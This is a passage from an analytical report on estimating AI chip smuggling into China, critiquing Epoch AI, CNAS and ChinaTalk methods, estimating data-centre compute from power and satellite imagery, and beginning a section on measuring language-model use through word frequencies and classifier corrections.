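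Megaspeed's missing chips are the other large entry, at about 111,000 H100e. Adding them to the Supermicro case would count chips twice if Megaspeed had been the unnamed buyer, but Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer (The Standard, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026). Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, but the US government's statement on the investigation announced no charges against the company (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Such investigations can end without charges (The Straits Times, *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*).

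The other ten entries total only about 30,000 H100e. One is a Florida case in which a sham property company allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further shipments in that case, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200s. It also describes three business partners who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that order, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

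Epoch AI leaves known failures out of its list, and has to, because the formula would scale them up. If each of the 600 servers held the usual eight chips, the order was for 4,800 chips. Counting those as smuggled and dividing by 25% would add 19,200 chips to the total, even though none of the ordered chips left the supplier.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* describes a Taiwanese case that became public after Epoch AI's report. Prosecutors allege that a network smuggled 74 servers to China and then tried to send another 56, which the coast guard seized. Only the 74 belong in C. Nvidia disputes the charges against its employee, saying it found no sign that he knew of the alleged diversion by people at other companies.

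Sun's guilty plea is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reports that Huang argued the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track.

### Why dividing the list gives too high a total

Epoch AI's twelve entries add up to about 282,000 H100e. At the median, it assumes that 80% of the reported volume is accurate and that about 25% of smuggling has been detected. The formula then gives 282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls this side of its model the diversion estimate because it counts chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Its own median for that estimate is only 530,000 H100e.

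The reason is that 282,000 counts every case at its full alleged size, while Epoch AI discounts the two largest before it divides. It counts between half and all of the alleged amount in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. At the midpoints of those ranges, the sum of the cases falls from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. Applying the general 80% discount and the detection rate then gives about 610,000. To get 530,000, the sum would have to be about 165,000, so Epoch AI's model probably gives more weight to the lower halves of the two ranges.

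Each H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total, so the result is very sensitive to the two big cases. If Megaspeed turned out to have smuggled nothing, the midpoint calculation would fall by almost 180,000 H100e, about six times the ten small cases combined.

### The borrowed detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose its median estimate of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33% respectively. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually reconstruct earlier deals. A customs officer who seizes one package of drugs learns little about earlier ones. The Supermicro case fits this argument because a single investigation uncovered two years of purchases.

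The analogy could still be too optimistic, because export enforcement has much less information and access than tax authorities, who have a return from most of the people they investigate, or auditors, who can read a company's books. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limited what it could investigate inside China. Investigations also take years to become public, so some schemes from 2025 were bound to be missing from a list compiled in April 2026.

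But 25% may also be too low. A detection rate can be a share of schemes or a share of volume, and the formula requires the share of volume. Suppose two smuggling schemes moved 100,000 chips each and eight others moved 5,000 each. If investigators find only the two big ones, they have found 20% of the schemes but 83% of the chips. Dividing the 200,000 detected chips by 20% would give a total of a million, when the true total is 240,000. Two schemes make up nine tenths of the volume on Epoch AI's list, so a rate based on counts of tax evaders or fraudulent companies could greatly inflate the total.

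#### Two ranges for one rate

Epoch AI gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate. The main text gives 10 to 80% with a median of 25%, and a note gives 10 to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The note probably describes the model that Epoch AI ran, because its median matches its interval if the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The median of that distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10 to 60% but 28% for 10 to 80%.

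The discrepancy mainly affects the low totals. If 130,000 H100e of detected chips really arrived, as the median of 530,000 roughly implies, a detection rate of 60% gives a total of about 217,000 and a rate of 80% gives about 163,000. The median changes little and the top of the range hardly at all, because both intervals start at 10%.

The detection rate is the main source of uncertainty in the diversion estimate. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about two thirds of the estimate's variance if the interval for the rate is 10 to 60%, and about nine tenths if it is 10 to 80%. More careful work on individual cases therefore can't narrow the estimate much.

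#### What a new case should change

A fixed detection rate also makes the estimated total rise whenever a new case comes to light, even though the discovery doesn't change how many chips were smuggled. Without the Supermicro case, Epoch AI's list would have come to about 141,000 H100e, and the simple formula would have given a total of 450,000. With the case, the formula gives 900,000. If 450,000 had been right, it would already have included the Supermicro servers as undetected volume, so the Supermicro indictment should have raised the detection rate from 25% to 50% and left the total unchanged.

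A case of this size is a reason to change both the estimated total and d, because it suggests that smuggling is more extensive than people thought and also means that less of it remains hidden. An estimator who treats d as a constant changes only the total. Setting d as of a particular date and reconsidering it every time the list grows fixes this.

### Counting sellers inside China

Smuggled chips also leave evidence when they are sold in China, where dealers advertise them openly. CNAS used this market to estimate smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI later built on its method. The basic calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

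CNAS based its estimate of the number of sellers on a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, which found about 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips and was able to verify 25 of them. The true number could be lower, because some advertisers may have had nothing to sell or run several shops, or higher, because other sellers may not have advertised. CNAS therefore used a 90% interval of 38 to 150, roughly half to double the reported number.

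The volume per seller is much less certain than the number of sellers. CNAS assumed that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. That is a 59-fold range, compared with a fourfold range for the number of sellers. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller a year, which multiply to nearly 120,000 chips a year.

CNAS's summary of press reports puts average sales at about 200 chips a year per seller, or 17 a month, which is the lowest volume in the range it assumed. Seventy sellers at 200 chips each would have sold 14,000 chips in 2024, a tenth of CNAS's final estimate. CNAS justified the higher volumes by citing single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and large dealers whom reporters may have missed. It also acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones. Its final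 estimate therefore depends more on a judgement about unreported sales than on the count of sellers.

#### The online listings

CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 of them for complete servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips, which is the source of CNAS's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024.

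The listings are good evidence that a market existed but, as CNAS itself says, weak evidence about its volume. Some are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and large buyers would deal with suppliers directly. The stated stocks are also hard to reconcile with the reported sales. At 200 chips a year, a seller with 1,200 in stock would need six years to sell them. Either the sellers were exaggerating, perhaps by advertising chips they hoped to obtain from the same few wholesalers, or they sold far more than the press reports suggest.

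#### From sellers to a national total

In addition to small sellers, CNAS considered a second route, in which cloud companies in South-East Asia would buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. It allowed for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. CNAS gave a 75% chance to small sellers being the only major route in 2024, 20% to both routes operating, and 5% to the whole framework being wrong. The resulting median was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval that Epoch AI gives as roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

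That was a big change from October 2023, when CNAS gave a concerted smuggling effort an even chance of exceeding 12,500 chips in 2024. The 20% chance of bulk buying now looks low too, at least as a guide to later years. Both large cases on Epoch AI's list involve a company in South-East Asia that bought servers in bulk.

Epoch AI kept CNAS's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It mostly kept the volume range too, but allowed for bigger dealers during the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. The *Financial Times* had reported that one such dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

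Epoch AI also changed how the model handles differences between sellers. If the model picks one average volume for all sellers, the whole market is either tiny or enormous, and the interval becomes extremely wide. If it picks a separate volume for each seller, high and low values cancel out. With 75 sellers, the total would then stay within about a quarter of its average, which is far too precise for a market that nobody has surveyed. Epoch AI compromised by letting sellers differ but also share good and bad years. This doesn't change the average volume, but it largely determines how uncertain the result appears.

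Some companies may import chips for themselves without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. One reason it gives is that every known case of diversion involved a middleman, but schemes without middlemen are less likely to become known because fewer people could talk to a reporter. The resulting resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

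### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI and CNAS both used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers chose, calculates the total, and repeats this with new values. ChinaTalk's version did this 200,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Repeating the calculation shows what the researchers' assumptions about the inputs imply for the total, but it adds no information about smuggling.

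Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI's diversion and resale models should give the same total. Epoch AI combined them by repeatedly drawing a random total from each and averaging the two, with somewhat more weight on diversion. This gave a headline estimate of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined interval is narrower than either original. When the two totals are drawn separately, a very low value from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary value from the other, which makes the result less extreme. Averaging also raises the median, as Epoch AI notes, because both distributions have a long upper tail. A weighted midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 would be about 600,000.

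Pooling the distributions is an alternative. Each run of the simulation uses the total from one model, chosen at random, instead of averaging the two, so the result keeps low and high totals from both. The last two rows of the table are approximations that give diversion a weight of 60% and treat both distributions as lognormal.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion model alone | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
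| Resale model alone | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Average of the draws, as published by Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average, if both models err together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Pooled distributions | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

Averaging independent draws with the same weight and shapes gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million. This almost exactly matches the published result, so Epoch AI seems to have treated the errors in its two models as unrelated.

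#### How much evidence the models share

Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale cases, because the same article described both how a dealer obtained chips and how he sold them. These five cases involve about 9,300 chips, or 6% of the chips on the diversion list, so the overlap looks harmless if we consider only the named cases.

A larger overlap may involve the largest resale figure, the *Financial Times* report that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025. The $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China early in that period. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those servers could have sold for $770 million to $1 billion. They might account for most of the sales the newspaper found, or for much less, because its reporters also saw Dell and Asus servers and Epoch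 AI says it cannot tell how far the two sets of chips overlap.

This overlap weakens the case for treating the models' errors as unrelated, but it does not count any chips twice, because each model estimates the same quantity. If sellers exaggerated to reporters in 2024, for instance, that would inflate both the dealers' cases on the diversion list and the volumes in the resale model. But the errors are unlikely to match perfectly, because the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures come mainly from court papers and import records. A reasonable interval would lie between the published one and the wider ones in the table, with a lower end between 200,000 and 290,000 and an upper end between 1.6 and 1.9 million.

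One of Epoch AI's main claims is that the true total is almost certainly more than 300,000 H100e. The averaged distribution supports this claim, with about a 6% chance of a lower total. But that chance is about one in five in the diversion model alone and about one in six in the pooled distribution. On this evidence, the total is likely, but not almost certain, to be above 300,000.

### Three estimates and their common inputs

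ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e and CNAS's figure for 2024 look like two independent checks on Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares the medians year by year:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, or 103,000 H100e | 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimates 24% more smuggled chips than CNAS for 2024 and 30% more than ChinaTalk for 2025, but 54% more computing power in both years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67% were and that the rest were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both involve many Blackwells, which supports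 Epoch AI's mix if undetected schemes resemble detected ones.

ChinaTalk's cumulative total also counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although many would have been weaker A100s. Using the table's figure of 103,000 H100e instead would lower the total to about 415,000.

The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes, which are based on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. If those reporters misjudged the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

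The Supermicro indictment also affects both estimates for 2025. ChinaTalk's median for that year rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the news, because Aqib Zakaria raised the lower bound of his simulation. This is a milder form of the problem with a fixed detection rate, since the indictment revealed chips that an estimate of total smuggling was already supposed to include.

Epoch AI's database of chip owners can't serve as a check on its smuggling estimate either, because the database has included that estimate since 30 April 2026, the day after Epoch AI published it.

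The three estimates share an order of magnitude, which has some outside support. The named cases alone make a total of a few thousand chips implausible, and the resale market would be hard to explain without a steady supply. None of the shared evidence can establish whether the total by the end of 2025 was 300,000 or a million H100e.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists have a way to estimate a hidden total without borrowing a detection rate. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. Later they catch a second sample and see how many are marked. If n₁ is the number in the first sample, n₂ the number in the second and m the number in both, the estimated population is:

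N = n₁·n₂ / m

The same calculation works with two lists of smuggling schemes. Suppose prosecutors know of 20 schemes and journalists know of 15, with six on both lists. Prosecutors have then found six of the journalists' 15, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all schemes, the total is 50. The two lists contain 29 different schemes, so 21 remain undetected and the joint detection rate is 58%.

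The method depends on the two lists being independent, so that journalists are equally likely to learn of a scheme whether or not prosecutors know about it. But journalists read indictments and prosecutors read newspapers, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. If the overlap rose from six schemes to 12, the formula would give a total of 25, only two more than the 23 schemes already known. The estimate can also be too high if the lists cover different parts of the trade. If prosecutors mostly find exporters and journalists mostly find dealers in China, the overlap might be only two schemes, and the estimate would rise to 150.

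The formula fails badly on Epoch AI's two lists. The diversion list has 12 cases. The resale list has five cases with a named or described dealer, and all five are also on the diversion list. The formula gives 12 × 5 / 5 = 12, which would mean that every scheme has been found. This result is absurd because the five cases were not detected twice. Epoch AI put them on both lists because a single article had described both ends of the deal.

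Counting chips instead of schemes does not help. The diversion list contains about 157,000 chips. The resale list contains about 33,000, of which 24,000 come from the *Financial Times* report. If none of those 24,000 are on the diversion list, the overlap is 9,300 chips and the formula gives a total of about 560,000. If all of them are in the Supermicro servers on that list, the overlap is 33,000 and the total is 157,000. Nobody has been able to establish which overlap is right. Chips also come to light thousands at a time, when an investigator exposes a scheme, so even a correct overlap would carry much less information than the same number of chips found separately.

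More press coverage would not provide a second independent list. CNAS cites six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling, but reports of any one case tend to come from a single source. For example, CNAS's paper, Epoch AI's list and Quartz's article all took their account of the order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million from The Information.

C4ADS comes closer to an independent source because it used trade data and Chinese procurement records, but the 56 chips it identified at universities and research institutions are too few for a useful comparison. Matching its records to indictments is also hard when the purchase record names only the final buyer and the indictment names only the smuggler. If the two sources had no cases in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

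Serial numbers could solve the matching problem. If investigators could inspect a random sample of smuggled chips in China and Nvidia could trace each one to its first buyer, the share that had passed through companies on the case list would directly measure the detection rate. If 40 of 100 sampled chips came from known schemes, the estimated rate would be about 40%, with a 90% interval of roughly 32 to 48%. That interval is far narrower than Epoch AI's 10 to 60%, but a random sample would be hard to get because the owners have strong reasons to hide where the chips came from.

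## Power use and data-centre buildings

Power use and cooling equipment can serve as proxies for compute, both at unannounced sites and at known sites whose operators don't say what is inside. An AI chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and a large building full of chips usually needs visible equipment to remove that heat. Owners of smuggled chips can hide where the chips came from, but they still have to power and cool them.

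### From electricity to compute

The number of operations that a site performs is:

C = P·s·e·u·t

P is the site's electrical power in watts, s is the share of that power that reaches the AI chips, and e is the number of operations the chips can perform per joule. u is utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, and t is the time in seconds. P·s·e gives the site's peak speed, and dividing that by the peak speed of one H100 gives the site's capacity in H100e. u and t are needed only to estimate how much work the site has done.

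| Term | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| Power | Cooling equipment, substations, generators and permits indicate the capacity, though not the actual use. |
| Share reaching the chips | Data sheets and industry averages give typical values. |
| Operations per joule | This depends on the chip model, which outsiders usually have to infer from the owner and the opening date. |
| Utilisation | Almost nothing. |
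| Time | Images show roughly when a building began operating. |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. At that rate, a 100 MW site could hold about 83,000 H100s. If its chips performed twice as many operations per joule, the site could hold about 167,000 H100 equivalents.

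The ratio is uncertain even for a well-documented chip like the H100, which draws up to 700 watts by itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies a chip's power by 2.03 to include the rest of the computer system, then by 1.10 (for 2025) to include cooling and other losses in the building. That comes to almost 1.6 kilowatts per H100, so 100 MW would support only 64,000 of them. The same paper lists xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The figure of 83,000 may therefore be up to 30% too high.

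These are all peak figures, and the average power of a working machine is lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that peak power was about 1.5 times average power for machines with both figures. At that ratio, dividing a site's average power by the peak power per chip would undercount its chips by about a third.

Utilisation is even harder to estimate. The 83,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in a year at 40% utilisation and half as many at 20%, but the building would look the same from outside in both cases. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, but that the limit is much tighter when inspectors can add other checks.

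### Looking for smuggled chips in electricity data

Epoch AI estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China. If they were all H100s, at 1.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 0.8 gigawatts, or about 0.35 to 1.9 gigawatts across Epoch's 90% interval. Newer chips, such as the smuggled Blackwells, would need less power for the same compute.

China could easily supply that much. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI developer DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia intended to use power on the scale of a gigawatt. If completed, that site alone could use more electricity than the central estimate for all smuggled chips. In the investment commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity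 by the end of 2026. His figure is rough, but it suggests plenty of room for other hardware. The power check therefore does not rule out any total in Epoch AI's interval.

The smuggled chips would be hard to detect in national electricity statistics. Running all year, a load of 0.8 gigawatts uses about 7 terawatt-hours, or about 0.07% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses annually. To detect that load, an analyst would have to know the country's other electricity use to well within 0.07%. If national consumption grows by 5% a year, the annual total rises by 7 terawatt-hours in about five days.

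Provincial data would be more sensitive. If all the chips were in one province that used 200 terawatt-hours a year, they would account for 3.5% of that, which a careful analyst might notice. But legal data centres would be growing in the same places. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that companies have built dozens in the south-western province of Guizhou in recent years, as part of a government strategy.

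The chips are also unlikely to be in one place. At 5,000 H100s per site, they would fill 132 sites, each using 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart compare 6 MW to the use of about 5,500 American homes, and consider it too small a load to be useful for finding secret data centres. Many of the chips may not be in secret buildings. At the universities that C4ADS identified as buyers, a utility would see only a known customer using somewhat more power, and couldn't tell from electricity data whether the chips were smuggled or legal.

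### Reading a site from above

Analysts have had more success with individual large sites. Epoch AI finds candidates through company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. It then looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power mainly from its cooling units. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power, which is the power available to the computers. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a cooling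 capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in the site's permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Most sites can't be checked so precisely. The product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. Epoch AI found that its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could obtain, such as power calculated from a known number of chips. They agree partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. Its further analysis is a better guide to accuracy, and puts 80% of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

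Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's model initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that produced a plausible figure would be much harder to catch. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

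Permits and company statements help where they exist. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources of evidence, which put each building's power between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The images are independent of the operators, but the study's author worked on Epoch AI's project and drew on its data, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's method.

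Converting a site's power use to H100e requires knowing which chips it runs. When nobody has disclosed this, Epoch AI infers the chip model from its own data on who owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. The site estimate therefore depends on the sales estimates, so it can't be used to confirm them.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its directory of data centres, applies these steps to a campus in Inner Mongolia. It uses seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips. The buildings in one of the campus's three zones lack the cooling capacity that AI chips would need.

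The analysts found four buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a news account of the accompanying report, gives their combined capacity as 286 MW. Not all the racks are full, so Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the wider Horinger New Area. The result is about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI projects for when the fourth building opens at the end of 2026. The three buildings already operating have an IT power of 170 MW.

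The analysts dated each building's opening from small signs of activity in satellite images. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had new cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane was still over it. By 12 May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Its start date is therefore uncertain by up to two months. Over that period, the estimate for the campus rose from 19,000 to 41,000 H100e.

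Epoch AI estimates that the campus had reached 81,000 H100 equivalents by August, with a third building in service. Xataka reports that this figure represents about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. The campus has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI estimated the site's power at 286 MW from its cooling units, and checked this against estimates from the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The generator estimate may be low because operators sometimes install much less backup power than a site can use.

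The estimate of 81,000 H100e is less certain than this agreement suggests. If the IT power is wrong by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the compute could be anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. The occupancy rate matters nearly as much. It applies to a whole district, and if the AI buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e.

The substation and generators don't show whether the campus uses Huawei or Nvidia chips, and the cooling units would look much the same in photographs either way. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If the same 170 MW supplied Nvidia's chips instead, the campus would have around 200,000 H100e. Huawei is unlikely to have filled a flagship site with a competitor's chips, but if a data centre's owner were unknown, not knowing the chip type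 would be a serious problem for estimating its compute.

### Many buildings use this much power

A load of 10 MW is large for a building but common for a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. The estimate comes from a 2023 survey and has 70% confidence. According to the survey, the range is probably too low because data were missing for many Chinese and company-owned sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still used it after three years of rapid construction, which suggests that public counts are poor.

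Most data centres were not mainly for AI, at least until recently. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI accounted for over 80% of data-centre power, a share that has probably fallen since. Cryptocurrency mines are also heavy, steady users of electricity, though they are not data centres in the usual sense. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

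Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that use over 10 MW, and 100 of them are full of AI chips. A test that recognises 95% of the AI sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 95 AI sites and 90 ordinary ones. If the sites are of similar size, adding up the flagged ones would give an estimate nearly double the true AI capacity, even though the test classifies about 90% of sites correctly.

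A site's power density is better evidence of AI computing than its total load. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that AI hardware uses an exceptional amount of power in a small volume. The amount of cooling equipment beside a building of known size therefore suggests whether it houses AI hardware, and Epoch AI used this reasoning to exclude one zone at Horinger while counting the others.

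All of these signs weaken as sites get smaller, because more ordinary buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that large facilities are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but that detection is much less reliable for smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding data centres. But an estimate of a national total can combine methods, using a list of large sites as a minimum and adding to it with other methods.

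### What the cluster databases miss

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Its coverage was higher for the best-known machines, and it included about half the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Epoch AI's newer data-centre database covered 46% of deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Earlier that year, Koopmanschap and Barten had estimated that 15% of AI chips were at sites Epoch AI had identified. Anyone who measured growth from the database's total would count much of this increase in coverage as new construction.

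The missing capacity may be in older or smaller sites rather than secret ones. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it notes that sites under 100 MW are harder to find but can add up to a lot of power (Epoch AI, 2026). Many of China's chips seem to be in such sites. Horinger, one of the country's larger sites, has 81,000 H100e, which is less than 5% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in China at the end of 2025.

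Chinese sites also leave less of a public record. Epoch AI relies on permits for details that images can't show, and the number of permits online varies by country. In 2022, Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, presumably to avoid scrutiny and sanctions. However, Heffernan reports that a Chinese system, LineShine, leads the November 2026 list. The TOP500 ranks scientific machines, so it provides little information about the clusters that companies use for AI.

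*Trends in AI Supercomputers* does not disclose its method for finding Chinese machines, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been altered or replaced with malware. This protects its sources but makes the Chinese figures harder for others to check. The researchers believe that growing secrecy has not reduced their coverage of China and that the distribution between countries is broadly representative. But if their dataset included Chinese machines at only half the rate of others, China's true share would be about 26% instead of 15%.

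The database's 46% coverage is a worldwide average, and coverage of China could be far lower, so dividing a Chinese total by 46% would not correct the undercount. The Chinese totals are best treated as lower bounds, though a site estimate can be too high. If Horinger actually had 58,000 H100e, for example, the database would have overestimated its capacity by 23,000.

### A changing conversion ratio

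The ratio used to convert power into compute also goes out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance per watt of leading machines rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, while Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of about 1.6 for chips. Over three years, that is an increase of 2.4 to 4.1 times. An estimator who applied a 2023 ratio to a site filled with new chips in 2026 would therefore count only about a quarter to two fifths of its compute.

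The ratio of compute to power can change a great deal at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the data centre has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Power would rise by two thirds while compute more than quadrupled.

At Horinger, by contrast, computing capacity per megawatt is projected to fall. The three operating buildings have about 480 H100e per megawatt, but Epoch AI expects a further building in early 2028 to have only about 270, with 37,000 H100e for 135 MW. At the old ratio, 135 MW would supply 64,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill the building with its newer Ascend 950DT, which on these figures has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, compared with 76% for the 910C.

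The newer chips may still be better for some jobs. According to TechNode, DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of them to run its models for users. At half an H100e each, they would add about 80,000 H100e to China's total, roughly as much as the Horinger campus has now.

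## Traces of model use in text, searches and accounts

Researchers can't count ChatGPT users in Shanghai from customs returns or satellite images, because those users don't import chips or need a substation. OpenAI's logs are private, so researchers have looked for other traces of use, starting with published text.

### Telltale words and the classifier's errors

Language models use some words much more often than people do, and others less often. In scientific prose, for example, early ChatGPT used "delve" and "intricate" far more than human writers did. The frequency of "delve" across thousands of papers can show roughly how many of them a model helped to write, though a single use doesn't prove that a model helped with a particular paper.

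Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts that scientists write alone and in 21% of abstracts that a model has polished. If 4% of this year's abstracts contain it, the polished share is (4 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 15%. The same calculation works for words that polishing makes less common. If a word appears in 30% of unassisted abstracts and 10% of polished ones, a fall to 27% also implies a polished share of 15%. In the terms of the electricity example, the baseline z is the word's frequency in unassisted text, and the conversion ratio k is the difference between the two frequencies.

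A classifier extends this to the whole vocabulary. It flags each text as assisted or unassisted, and its errors are of two kinds. Its sensitivity is the share of assisted texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unassisted texts that it flags by mistake. If the true assisted share is a, then:

flagged share = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

Solving for a gives the correction:

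a = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a classifier flags 15% of texts and has a false-positive rate of 2.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true share of assisted texts is (15 − 2.5) / (80 − 2.5), or about 16%. The correction is small because the false positives nearly offset the assisted texts that the classifier missed. At these error rates, the two would cancel if the true share were about 11%. The flagged share is too high when the true share is below that and too low when it is above.

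The estimate depends more on the classifier's sensitivity when use is common, and more on its false-positive rate when use is rare. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 16% to 22%. If the classifier flagged only 4% of texts, the corrected share would be 1.9% with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but 0.7% with a rate of 3.5%.

### ChatGPT where OpenAI does not offer it

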